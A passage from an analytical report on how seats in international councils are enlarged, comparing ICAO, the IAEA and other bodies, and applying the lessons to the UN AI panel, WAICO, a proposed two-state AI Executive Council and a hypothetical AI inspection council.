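At the IAEA, however, most governments that have not accepted the amendment enlarging the Board have not accepted the amendment allowing two-year budgets either.

### The International Civil Aviation Organization, 2016–26

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for air travel. In October 2016 its Assembly, in which all members sit, approved an increase in the size of its Council from 36 states to 40. The UK government's *Protocol relating to an Amendment to Article 50(a)* (2022) says the purpose was to improve balance through wider representation.

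ICAO's founding convention lets the Assembly set how many ratifications an amendment needs, as long as the number is at least two thirds of the members. The Assembly chose 128, the minimum for 191 members. That number stayed fixed regardless of how many states joined later.

Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify, according to the Centre for Aviation's *ICAO Council to expand from 36 to 40 member states* (2026), and the amendment took effect on 12 June 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol relating to an amendment to Article 50(a)* shows that Antigua and Barbuda ratified on 2 July, bringing the total to at least 129.

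Fixing the number of ratifications required made almost no difference at ICAO, which gained only two members in those years. A threshold of two thirds of current members would have been 129 out of 193. Antigua and Barbuda's ratification would have met it, so the fixed number saved three weeks at most. A fixed threshold would have helped the IAEA's 1999 amendment more, but not enough to bring it into force.

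The amendment formally applies only to the states that have ratified it, but ICAO treats the Council as having 40 members for all states and invited all 193 to elect the additional four. The election took place at an extraordinary session on 20 November 2026, more than ten years after the Assembly approved the seats. Ethiopia and Türkiye each won 133 votes, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110 (allAfrica, *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*, 2026). They will serve until the next regular election in 2028 (Thome, *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council*, 2026).

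ICAO had enlarged its Council four times before, and most of these enlargements took longer than the one before:

| Approved | Council members | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 21 to 27 | 1 year 1 month |
| 1971 | 27 to 30 | 1 year 10 months |
| 1974 | 30 to 33 | 5 years 4 months |
| 1990 | 33 to 36 | 12 years 1 month |
| 2016 | 36 to 40 | 9 years 8 months |

The dates for 1961 come from LegaCarta's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*. The convention's rule on amendments did not change, so it cannot explain why one enlargement took thirteen months and a later one took a decade. The IAEA's amendments slowed similarly. The first took sixteen months, and the fourth has still not taken effect after more than 27 years.

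### Seven amendments compared

The World Health Organization (WHO) added two seats to its Executive Board, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping, approved twelve more for its Council.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) kept its Executive Board at 24 seats but changed how members fill them. Its five largest shareholders lost the right to appoint their own directors, and all directors are now elected. Advanced European countries also agreed to give up two seats.

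| Body and year of approval | Seats | Ratifications needed | Moves with membership? | Indispensable consent | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, 1963 | 11 to 15 | Two thirds of members | Yes | All five permanent members | 1.7 years |
| ECOSOC, 1971 | 27 to 54 | Two thirds of members | Yes | All five permanent members | 1.8 years |
| ILO Governing Body, 1986 | 56 to 112 | Two thirds of members | Yes | Any five of the ten chief industrial states | Not in force after 40 years |
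| WHO Executive Board, 1998 | 32 to 34 | Two thirds of members | Yes | None | 7.3 years |
| IMF Executive Board, 2010 | 24, unchanged | Three fifths of members, with 85% of the votes | Yes | The United States | 5.1 years |
| ICAO Council, 2016 | 36 to 40 | 128, fixed in advance | No | None | 9.7 years |
| IMO Council, 2021 | 40 to 52 | Two thirds of members, then a twelve-month wait | Yes | None | Not in force after 5 years |

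The United States can veto amendments to the IMF's rules because an amendment needs 85% of the votes and the United States holds about a sixth of them. Votes are weighted roughly by economic size, and the rules do not name the United States. More than three fifths of the members had ratified the 2010 reform well before the US Congress approved it in December 2015, and it took effect the following month.

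The IMO's amendment has no such obstacle but has made little progress. The IMO Assembly urged members to bring it into force by 2025, but by April 2026 the United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* listed only 35 ratifications. Seven came in 2022, sixteen in 2023, eight in 2024 and four in 2025. The amendment needs 118, based on the membership of 176 given in InterManager's *IMO Council 137th Session* (2026). The new seats would take effect twelve months after that number is reached, according to the IMO's convention as quoted in i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17, 18, 19 and 81*.

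As at the ILO, most governments willing to ratify did so in the first few years, and ratifications then slowed. The early pace of ratification is therefore a poor guide to when an amendment will take effect.

### A draft that needed only a vote

All seven amendments required ratification by national governments. In 1947 the negotiators of a proposed International Trade Organization considered allowing amendments without ratification. The organisation was to have been the UN's trade agency, with a conference of all members and a smaller executive board.

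A page of the draft charter in the New Zealand archive Papers Past contains two alternative articles on the executive board. The first gave some seats to named states and others to groups of states, while the second limited the board to fifteen elected members. Both allowed the conference to enlarge the board by a two-thirds vote if the board recommended it. The new seats would not have needed ratification, so the conference could have filled them as soon as it had voted.

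The first alternative also dealt with other changes to the board:

| Change | What it required |
|---|---|
| Enlarging the board | A recommendation from the board and two thirds of the votes cast in the conference |
| Changing which states had reserved seats, how the groups elected members, or how states were grouped | A simple majority of the votes cast in the conference |
| Adjusting seats to the number of states in some groups | Nothing, because the text contained a scale |
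| Reviewing the whole article | Automatic, every three years |

Under the scale, one of the groups would have had one seat if it contained 4 to 6 states, two seats for 7 to 14, three for 15 to 20 and four for 21 to 27. Spain's later formula for the IAEA worked on the same principle but left the board to choose a factor, whereas the trade draft set the steps in advance.

The conference could have taken a reserved seat from a named state by a simple majority but would have needed two thirds to add a new one, which seems odd. The drafters may have expected trade to shift and wanted to keep the reserved seats up to date without letting the board grow too easily. A state with a reserved seat would have been less secure in it than a designated member of the IAEA Board is in practice.

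The need for the board's recommendation would have been the main obstacle to enlargement. Sitting members usually have something to lose from a larger board, and under this text a majority of them could have kept a proposal from reaching the conference. At the IAEA, by contrast, the General Conference approved the 1970 amendment without the Board's recommendation.

Nobody ever used these clauses, because the US Congress never approved the charter that negotiators completed in Havana in 1948, and the organisation did not come into being. The draft shows that governments once considered changing seats by vote alone, but not that such a rule would have worked. A conference that can rearrange seats quickly can also do so against the wishes of a large minority, and some states might have stayed out for that reason.

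### What made some enlargements fast

The two UN amendments faced the strictest rule in the table, since all five permanent members of the Security Council had to ratify them, yet they took effect fastest, each in less than two years. The WHO and ICAO amendments did not need ratification by any particular state, and each took more than seven years. Whether particular states can veto an amendment therefore does not by itself determine how quickly it takes effect.

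A more promising explanation is what the states with a veto stood to lose. The permanent members of the Security Council lost nothing when it was enlarged in 1965. The ILO's amendment would take reserved seats from the same states whose consent it needs, and after nearly four decades eight of the ten had not consented. The IMF case fits less well. The United States kept its veto and could easily elect its own director, yet Congress took five years to approve the reform.

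The date of an amendment matters at least as much. Every enlargement in this section that took less than two years, including ICAO's first two, was approved between 1961 and 1971. Many newly independent states were then joining these organisations and asking for seats, and the Cold War gave older members reason to seek their support. There were also fewer parliaments to persuade. Since 1974 every enlargement here has taken at least five years.

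A deadline may also have helped in 1965, when the United States met the UN's target with a day to spare. But a deadline alone is not enough, since the IMO's target of 2025 passed with less than a third of the required ratifications. Governments in 1965 also knew that a single permanent member could be blamed if its ratification was missing, whereas about 140 governments share responsibility for the IMO's delay.

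Seven amendments are too few to prove any of these explanations. The two UN cases had the same Charter, the same five veto holders and nearly the same decade, so they amount to little more than one independent case. Both also had the strictest rule and fell in the period when all amendments moved fastest, and the UN has no enlargement from a later period that would separate the effect of the rule from that of the period. ICAO is the only body with a fixed threshold, and its membership hardly changed.

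The table also leaves out every enlargement that failed before approval. UN members have negotiated over enlarging the Security Council again since the 1990s without amending the Charter, partly because any plan must satisfy all five permanent members. If a strict rule discourages governments from putting weak proposals to a vote, those that pass will tend to be easy to ratify, which would make Article 108 look faster than it is.

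## Seat rules in existing and proposed AI bodies

In February 2026 the United Nations appointed a panel of AI experts, and 38 states have since founded an AI organisation in Shanghai. Unlike the IAEA Board, neither body has the task of inspecting states and judging whether they have broken an agreement. So far, a council with that task exists only in proposals.

### The UN's panel of forty experts

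The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence on 26 August 2025 by resolution 79/325, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. Its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. They publish an annual assessment of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects.

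The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, as Secretary-General António Guterres said in the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, and do not represent their governments. The UN's draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) excluded military uses of AI from the panel's work. The panel can tell governments what the evidence shows, but it has no inspectors and makes no findings about a state's conduct.

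An open call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the UN. Amandeep Gill, Guterres's technology envoy, told journalists that expertise came first (UN Geneva, 2026). The selectors also considered discipline, gender, geography and governments' nominations, and looked for people from both developing and developed countries. No region had a fixed number of places.

The panel's membership is geographically broad. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, lists experts from Latvia, Uganda, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and two each from Germany and the United States. The panel also has one expert from Iran and one from Israel. Neither country needed admission to a regional group, so the dispute that has kept Israel out of MESA did not arise.

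Since two countries have two experts each, at most 38 countries have any expert on the panel, and at least 155 of the UN's 193 members have none. Those countries lose much less than a state without a seat on the IAEA Board, because the panel takes no votes that bind them. This probably made it easier to leave the regional balance to the Secretary-General's judgement.

Guterres announced his list of forty people for the AI panel on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly appointed all of them eight days later. The United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, and UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* mentions an objection that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Individual experts can serve whatever their governments think of the panel, but a government that rejected a council of states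 could leave its seat empty and ignore the council's decisions.

All forty terms end on 11 February 2029, so the General Assembly could change the panel's regional balance in a single round of appointments. At the IAEA, only eleven Board seats come up for election each year. The General Assembly could also change the number of experts with another resolution, which no parliament would have to ratify.

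### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 and eight more joined soon afterwards.

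China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and that 38 states were now founding members, but it still described the organisation as being in preparation (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

Under the agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council may admit observers and set up subsidiary bodies. Any state can join the organisation. SESEC does not report how many states will sit on the Council, how they will vote or how members can amend the agreement. It notes that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance.

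With 38 members, WAICO could give each one a seat on its Council. A Council of 35, the size of the IAEA Board, would leave out only three. The choice of seat rules would matter more if many other states joined, as they did at the IAEA, and members had to wait for a turn.

Regional quotas would be awkward for WAICO. The 37 states that SESEC lists fall into the five UN regional groups as follows:

| UN regional group | WAICO members |
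|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 15 |
| African | 13 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 5 |
| Eastern European | 4 |
| Western | 0 |

If WAICO copied the UN's quotas, the Western group's seats would stay empty. Using the IAEA's eight areas would cause other problems. Seven of the seventeen states on Kazakhstan's 2023 list of states without an area are members of WAICO, and four of them (Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan) still have no area. SESEC counts Russia as Asian, while the IAEA places it in Eastern Europe. If WAICO elected its Council by region, its members would again have to decide which region these states belong to.

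Allocating seats by AI capability would guarantee China a place but would not help much in choosing the other members, since SESEC considers most members' technological capabilities limited. SESEC also leaves open whether WAICO will become a plural body or a channel for Chinese standards. That depends partly on the voting rule. If the Council decided by majority, with one vote per member, the others could outvote China, but a consensus rule would give every member, including China, a veto.

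WAICO's priorities are helping developing countries build AI capacity, matching the supply of AI technology with demand, and supporting the UN's work. None of these requires inspections, so a Council seat would give a state influence over projects and perhaps standards, but not a vote on whether another state had broken the rules.

### A council of two

Guterres had already expressed support for an IAEA for AI when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, based partly on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

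*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Executive Council for a similar purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against building AI far more capable than people. The agreement would ban training runs (the computations that produce an AI model) of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A technical body under the council would coordinate the monitoring.

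Article III of the draft gives the Council two initial members, the United States and China. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget, approve inspections of suspected sites, and appoint and recall the Director-General of the technical body. It could make these decisions only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

Scher and colleagues present the Council as an imitation of the Board of Governors. It would have some of the same tasks but no elected members or regional seats. Article III also creates nothing like the General Conference. The excluded states would have a forum for consultation, but no assembly in which to vote for a larger Council, like the one African and Asian states used at the UN in 1963. The Council could invite selected states to join its debates without a vote, much as the IAEA Board did with Ghana and Tunisia in 1961.

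Unlike IAEA members that belong to no area, the excluded states would at least not have to pay into the regular budget, which only Council members would fund.

### How a third member could join

The Council "initially" has two members. Scher and colleagues expect that states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development may join, but Article III sets no procedure for adding them. If the Council itself had to decide, either founding member could presumably keep a third state out. Scher and colleagues leave the membership to negotiation and want few states to have a say in changing the agreement, so that it can be adapted quickly.

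Under the consensus rule, adding a seat to this Council would take more power from the existing members than adding one to the IAEA Board does. A new Board member slightly reduces the weight of each existing vote, but a third Council member would hold a veto alongside the United States and China, which could then no longer settle a matter between themselves.

Even then, a third Council member would not be equal to the United States and China, because the draft also names those two countries in its articles on verification. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and give written approval before any training run above 10²² operations. The technical body would pass all its information, unfiltered, to the two governments. The third member would get a vote and a share of the costs, but it would get these inspection and information rights only if the parties rewrote those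 articles too.

Scher and colleagues base the two seats on the current lead of the United States and China, which they expect to last for the foreseeable future. But they estimate that if those two countries stopped and nobody else did, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years, so a Council chosen for its members' capabilities could quickly become outdated. The agreement's worldwide cap on training would slow this process by making it hard for anyone to overtake the leaders. If the cap failed, however, the states catching up would be those whose cooperation the Council most needed, and they might have no seat.

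Capability alone would not secure a seat. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept the rules through a declaration or a separate arrangement, without joining the agreement. Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the Agency and the United States. Under this proposal, Taiwan would take on obligations central to the scheme without a vote on how the Council applied them.

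### Inspections and the veto

Any party to the draft agreement could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country would have to give access within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the decision would need consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the same rule at the IAEA, Niger alone could have stopped the Board from reporting Iran to the Security Council.

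Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the opposite rule. Under Article IX, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it, and the state to be inspected has no vote.

The veto has a practical justification. Neither country is likely to join an agreement that lets others send inspectors to its most sensitive sites against its will, and Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement must accommodate the interests of both. Each would keep its own intelligence services, which would do much of the monitoring under the draft, and could treat a refused inspection as a sign of cheating. This protects the two founding members from each other fairly well. Other states would have less protection, since they could neither block an inspection at home nor insist on one in the United States or China.

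Changing the technical limits would be simpler than changing the seats. If delay posed a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the limit on training computation for thirty days. The change would then lapse unless the Council approved it. Governments would not have to ratify a new text each time AI methods improved.

The draft has no official standing, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. The table compares its seat rules with those of the other bodies.

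| Body | Members | Basis for seats | Changing the seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Expertise, with geographical and gender balance | New appointments in 2029; another resolution could change the number |
| WAICO Council | Not stated in SESEC's account | Not stated in SESEC's account | Not stated in SESEC's account |
| Executive Council proposed by Scher and colleagues | 2 states at first | Power and AI capability | Left open: Article III allows for more members but sets no procedure |
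| IAEA Board | 35 states | Nuclear technology and region | Amendment of the Statute, with acceptance by two thirds of the members |

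## How seats in an AI council could be made easier to change

Governments that set up an AI body to inspect states and vote on breaches could settle how its seats will change before any state has a seat to lose. The IAEA's experience suggests a possible rule for each point at which its process failed:

| Problem at the IAEA | Rule that might help |
|---|---|
| Seat numbers are in the Statute, so each change needs acceptance by governments | Put the numbers in an annex that the members' conference can change by vote |
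| The number of acceptances needed rises as states join | Fix the number on the day of approval |
| A government that does nothing counts against the amendment | Treat silence as consent after a deadline |
| The Board stays the same size while the membership grows | Let the council grow by formula |
| Talks on seats can continue for decades without a result | Review the seats at set intervals, with a default outcome |
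| Twelve states have no group to nominate them | Place every state in a region when it joins, with a fallback seat |
| The new seats depend on an agreed area list | Decide regions and seat numbers separately |

An organisation with a 20-seat council might grow from 60 member states to 120. Five seats would go to the states most advanced in AI, and the members' conference would elect the other fifteen by region for two-year terms. With 60 members, each of the 55 states without a reserved seat would get a turn about every seven years. With 120 members and no new seats, the wait would be about fifteen years.

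The council is hypothetical and nobody has tested these rules together, so the conclusions about their effects are inferences from the IAEA's record and from other treaties.

### Changing seat numbers by vote

The treaty could set a range of 20 to 40 seats for the council, and an annex could give the current number and each region's share. The conference would change the annex by vote, and the change would bind every member without ratification.

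The size of the required majority would matter more than it does in the IAEA's General Conference, because no ratification stage would follow the vote. If the rule were two thirds of those present and voting, 61 of the 120 members would make a quorum, and with only 61 present, no more than 41 votes would be needed to rearrange the council. If the rule were two thirds of all members, it would take 80 votes, as many as ratification would require, but all 80 members could act on the same day.

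Many treaties have easier amendment rules for annexes. Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, surveyed 691 environmental treaties and found 491 amendment procedures, 163 of which covered only annexes. Just over half of those 163 let a majority adopt a change but let dissenting states opt out. Parties to the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals, for instance, can decline additions to its list, and Australia had accepted none of twenty.

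States cannot opt out of a change to a council in this way, and rules that bind unwilling states are much rarer than opt-outs. Bélanger and Morin found only sixteen procedures under which a state that rejects an amendment may be bound by it unless it leaves the treaty, and these mostly concern narrow or minor matters. Their survey covers environmental treaties, which mainly impose duties, so it may understate how acceptable such rules are for a council. The UN Charter and the IAEA Statute already bind every member to a new council size once enough states have ratified it, so binding unwilling states would be less unusual than dropping ratification altogether.

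Members of the test-ban treaty can change its list of states by region without amending the treaty, but the treaty itself sets the number of seats and each region's share, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996).

An AI council's fixed rules are probably easier to separate from its flexible ones at the start than later. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, a regional body that prepares joint positions for the UN's telecommunication agency, once drafted a plan to rearrange that agency's basic texts. Its *Draft APT Common Proposal* called for a more stable constitution and other texts that members could amend more easily. By 2014 the group was proposing to leave the structure unchanged, according to its *Asia-Pacific Common Proposals for the Work of the Conference* (2014).

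If seats could be changed by vote, a large minority would lose its protection. With 120 members, 80 could cut the share of the other 40 in a single vote. A minimum number of seats for each region, written into the treaty, would limit their losses, but if the minimums were too high, they would preserve the original split, as Article VI does.

### Ratification and silence

Some changes should stay out of the annex, such as new powers for the council or a size above 40. Suppose the conference approves a change of this kind while the organisation has 60 members, and two thirds must ratify it:

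| Members | Ratifications needed if the threshold moves | Needed if fixed on approval | Fixed number as a share of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 67% |
| 80 | 54 | 40 | 50% |
| 100 | 67 | 40 | 40% |
| 120 | 80 | 40 | 33% |

Parties to the Basel Convention, which controls trade in hazardous waste, have used both methods for the same amendment. In 1995 they approved a ban on exporting hazardous waste to developing countries. The ban needed acceptance by three quarters of the parties, but the date for counting them was not specified. UN lawyers advised in 2004 that the requirement was three quarters of the current parties. There were then 159, so the ban needed 120 acceptances, and would need more if other states joined. The lawyers later added that the parties could agree on a different reading, according to extracts published by the Basel Convention.

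In 2011 the parties to the Basel Convention decided to count only the states that had been parties in 1995 (Basel Convention's *Entry into force of the Ban Amendment*). There had been 87, so 66 of those had to accept. A campaign group's tally, the Basel Action Network's *Ban Ratification Deposit Box*, listed 51 acceptances at the time. Fixing the threshold nearly halved the number required, but the ban still did not take effect until 5 December 2019, eight years after that decision and 24 years after the parties approved the ban (Basel Convention's *Status of Ratifications*). At the IAEA, the enlargement would fall short of acceptances even if the threshold were fixed at its 1999 level.

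A fixed threshold also becomes less representative as an organisation grows. In the example, 40 ratifications would eventually come from only a third of the members but would bind the other 80, which could include important states. The NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Global ban on exporting hazardous waste to developing countries becomes law* noted that Japan, Russia, India and Brazil had not ratified the waste ban. That ban binds only parties that have accepted it, but a new council would bind every member.

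Another solution is to require new members to accept any pending amendment when they join. This would have brought the IAEA enlargement much closer to taking effect. If all 54 members added since 1999 had accepted it on joining, it would have 121 acceptances, one short of the 122 it needs. But the founders could lose control of the result. In the example, the 60 newcomers would supply 60 of the 80 ratifications needed, so an amendment could pass even if 40 of the 60 founders opposed it.

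Treating silence as consent would deal more directly with inertia. After the conference approved an amendment, each government would have eighteen months to object in writing, and the amendment would take effect for everyone unless more than a third of the members objected. With 120 members, blocking it would take 41 written objections, whereas under a moving ratification threshold 41 states could block it by doing nothing.

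If silence had counted as consent at the IAEA, 61 of the 182 members would have had to object to block the enlargement. More than a hundred have not accepted it, but very few have criticised it openly. Some of the others might have objected under such a rule, since at present they can block the amendment without explaining themselves. But it seems very unlikely that 61 would have, because many of the same governments voted for a resolution that called for acceptances. Paragraph K would still have stopped the enlargement, however, because silence would not have produced an area list.

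Such a rule would be hardest on small foreign ministries. Bélanger and Morin cite the concern that states with few diplomats could be bound without their consent. A longer deadline and repeated notices would help. But the right to object would offer only limited protection, because a state whose objection failed would have to accept the new council or leave.

### A council that grows by formula

Under the formula that Spain proposed for the IAEA, the Board would have chosen a factor, and with it the pace of growth. A scale fixed in the treaty would leave less to argue about. The example compares two scales and assumes that the number of reserved seats stays at five:

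| | No change | One seat for every six new members | One seat for every three members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats with 60 members | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Seats with 90 members | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Seats with 120 members | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Years between turns with 120 members | 15.3 | 9.2 | 6.6 |

The formula would also have to divide the elected seats among regions. Suppose one region grows from 12 members to 36, none with a reserved seat, while the rest of the membership grows from 48 to 84. If the region kept its three seats, its members' wait for a seat would rise from eight years to 24. If the council grew to 30 seats and the regions shared the 25 elected seats in proportion to their membership, this region would have seven or eight, and its members would wait nine or ten years.

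Adding seats would shift power even if no member lost one. On a council of 20, seven members can block a decision that needs two thirds. If the council added one seat and it went to someone outside that group, the other fourteen members would be exactly two thirds of 21 and could outvote the seven. Western states faced the same problem on the 35-member IAEA Board. Any bloc with close to a third of the seats would foresee this and might refuse a formula that would end its veto.

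Basing seats on the number of member states also gives governments a reason to recruit friendly states, since each new member would bring its region closer to another seat. And the council would grow whether or not a larger body worked well. The 40-seat cap would limit both problems, but the organisation could eventually outgrow it.

A review every six years would let members correct the formula. The conference could adopt different seat numbers with the votes of two thirds of all members. If it failed to agree, the formula's numbers would take effect at the next election.

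The default size, which applies when members fail to agree on a change, matters more than the review itself. The IAEA Board keeps its existing size by default, so states that are content with 35 seats only have to wait. If an AI council grew by default, the states that wanted a smaller council would have to find the votes. For example, if the council had 90 member states and the formula gave 25 seats, states that preferred 22 would need 60 votes, and 31 states could block them.

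Those 31 would then have little reason to compromise, even if most members thought 25 was too many. A default can only move the advantage from one side to the other. Regular reviews would also reopen the argument every six years, even when members had more urgent business.

### Placing every state in a region

The founding annex could list every state by region, including states that had not yet joined. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 1 to the Treaty* explains that the test-ban treaty's list is meant to cover all generally recognised states, not only those that took part in the negotiations. A new member would then have a region from its first day, without needing its neighbours' approval.

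The founders would have to settle the disputed cases before the treaty opened for signature, which could delay it, but they would do so before any state held one of the new seats. At the IAEA, by contrast, the Far East group had to consider how admitting Kazakhstan would affect South Korea's turn on the Board.

Listing a state in a region does not ensure that its neighbours will nominate it. One of the fifteen elected seats could therefore be set aside for states that their regions will not nominate, with priority for the state that has waited longest. The ILO's unratified amendment would reserve extra seats for a similar purpose.

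States that rely on the fallback seat should not serve much more often than other members. Suppose four of the 120 members needed it. If only those four rotated through it, each would serve two years in every eight, about twice as often as everyone else. Some states might then prefer to be excluded from a region, and regions would find it easier to leave out unpopular neighbours. If the four used the seat only every second term, and the regions took turns in between, each would serve two years in every sixteen, close to the general average. Even with a seat, they would still miss the regional consultations that precede many decisions.

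The conference should vote separately on moving a state between regions and on the number of seats, and neither decision should depend on the other. Members could then enlarge the council while a dispute over one state's region continued. They could no longer trade a placement for a seat, but at the IAEA such trading produced paragraph K.

The two questions cannot be entirely separate if a formula ties a region's seats to its membership. Moving one state could then give its new region an extra seat or take one from the region it left. The treaty could postpone any such change in seats until the next six-year review, so that nobody would move a state to gain a seat in the next election.

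### Which states are "most advanced in AI"

The United States and China would win reserved seats on most measures, but it is much less clear who should have the other three.

One possible measure is the number of leading AI models a country produces. *AI Index Report 2026*, from the Stanford research institute HAI, counts these using a list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI. In 2025 the United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea five. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each, so those four would tie for the fourth and fifth seats. A model counts for a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, so one researcher's employer could determine who sat on the council.

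Epoch AI selects the models by hand and adds older ones later, so its figures for past years change. Fudan University counts 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024, and The Next Web (2026) accordingly reported that China's count had doubled in a year. But according to Stanford HAI's report, releases fell in all the major areas in 2025. For both to be right, Epoch must since have added enough older models to push the 2024 totals above 50 for America and 30 for China. A state that lost a seat under the earlier count would have good reason to complain.

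Computing capacity is easier to define. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters and China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. However, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* notes that the data covered only 10–20% of world capacity and that the dataset has since been retired.

The order below the top two could change quickly. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists planned sites of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and several gigawatts each in India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Canada and Brazil. Stanford HAI puts the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, so the Emirati site alone would equal about a sixth of the current total. Companies may never build some of these sites. Still, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the Emirates and the United States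 as the most competitive places for data centres, mainly because operators there can get power quickly. If the council allocated seats by number of notable models, the Emirates would not be close to getting one.

Members would also have to decide whether computing power counts toward the country where it is located or the country of its owner. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If location counted, one of these companies could help a government win a seat by building data centers in its country. Governments control a smaller share of computing power than they used to. In the clusters covered by Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the private share of computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

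Ranking countries by chip production would give yet another order. Taiwan would come first, but it is not a UN member and China would oppose giving it a seat. China would do badly on this measure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia.

The performance of the best models can change from month to month. According to Fudan University, the lead passed between American and Chinese models several times from early 2025, and the gap was 2.7% in March 2026 (Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026)). These changes would not affect either country's seats, since both would qualify in first or second place, but they suggest that the treaty should rank states instead of setting a pass mark. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given AI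 capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a pass mark based on computation would be badly out of date after the six years between reviews, because a state could reach the same capability with 1/729 of the computation.

### Who would measure and decide

AI companies disclose less than they used to. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size or training time of several of their largest models. An organisation with inspectors could collect its own data. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each party would register every cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips and update the register at least every 90 days. Such a register would make computing capacity the most practical of these measures.

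It would also be an odd basis for reserving seats in an organisation meant to restrain AI development, because states would gain influence by building more of what the inspectors monitor. They might also exaggerate their capacity, although inspections would make that harder.

The test-ban treaty uses a better principle, giving at least a third of each region's council seats to states with nuclear capabilities relevant to the treaty. Each region ranks several criteria for choosing these states, including the number of monitoring stations a state hosts, its monitoring expertise and its contribution to the budget. The Arms Control Association explains that the aim is to give adequate representation to countries with a vested interest in the ban. An AI treaty could similarly favour states that supplied inspectors, chip-tracking technology or money.

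The treaty could name the United States and China and choose the other three states by their contribution to inspections. The two leaders would probably insist on guaranteed seats anyway, and naming them would avoid having to design a measure just to select them. But named seats would be very hard to take away if either country fell behind. All ten states that the IAEA seated as most advanced in 1957 are still on its Board.

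The sitting council should not choose the other three, because its reserved members would then be voting on their own seats, as they do at the IAEA. Instead, the organisation's staff could publish a ranking, an independent panel could hear disputes, as one does at the ILO, and the conference could have the power to reject the result by a two-thirds vote. The founders would still have to agree on the measure used for the ranking, and the IAEA's members never agreed on the weights for theirs. If the founders couldn't agree either, it would be more honest to let the regions elect these three members as well.

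### Parliaments and the leading AI states

A parliament ratifying the treaty would approve the range of seat numbers, the formula and the voting rule, and any change outside them would need another vote in that parliament. Otherwise, a parliament that approved a council of 20 might reasonably object if the council grew to 40 without another vote. This approach works for changes in seat numbers because their limits are known in advance.

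It works less well for amendments that take effect when governments do not object by a deadline. A government could let the deadline pass without telling its parliament, and the treaty could not prevent that. National law could require the government to consult parliament first, but some constitutions may demand express approval of every treaty amendment. There is no good solution for those states, which would have to change their own law, seek an exemption or stay out. Exempting many states would bring back the delay that the rule was meant to end.

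The leading AI states might object that others could outvote them. In the example, the United States and China would together have two of the 20 votes on the council and two of the 120 in the conference. Bélanger and Morin found that environmental treaties to which the United States or Russia belongs are more likely to let any party veto an amendment. This is what one would expect if powerful states demanded vetoes, but the correlation does not prove that they did. China's treaties more often allow amendment by a majority, partly because most of them are large, and such rules are common in large treaties.

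Some treaties protect the most important parties without giving everyone a veto. Under the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, a majority can bind the other parties to an amendment, but any of the original parties can block it. Bélanger and Morin also describe a different arrangement in the organisation of tropical timber producers and consumers, where each side holds 1,000 votes and an amendment needs a large majority on both sides.

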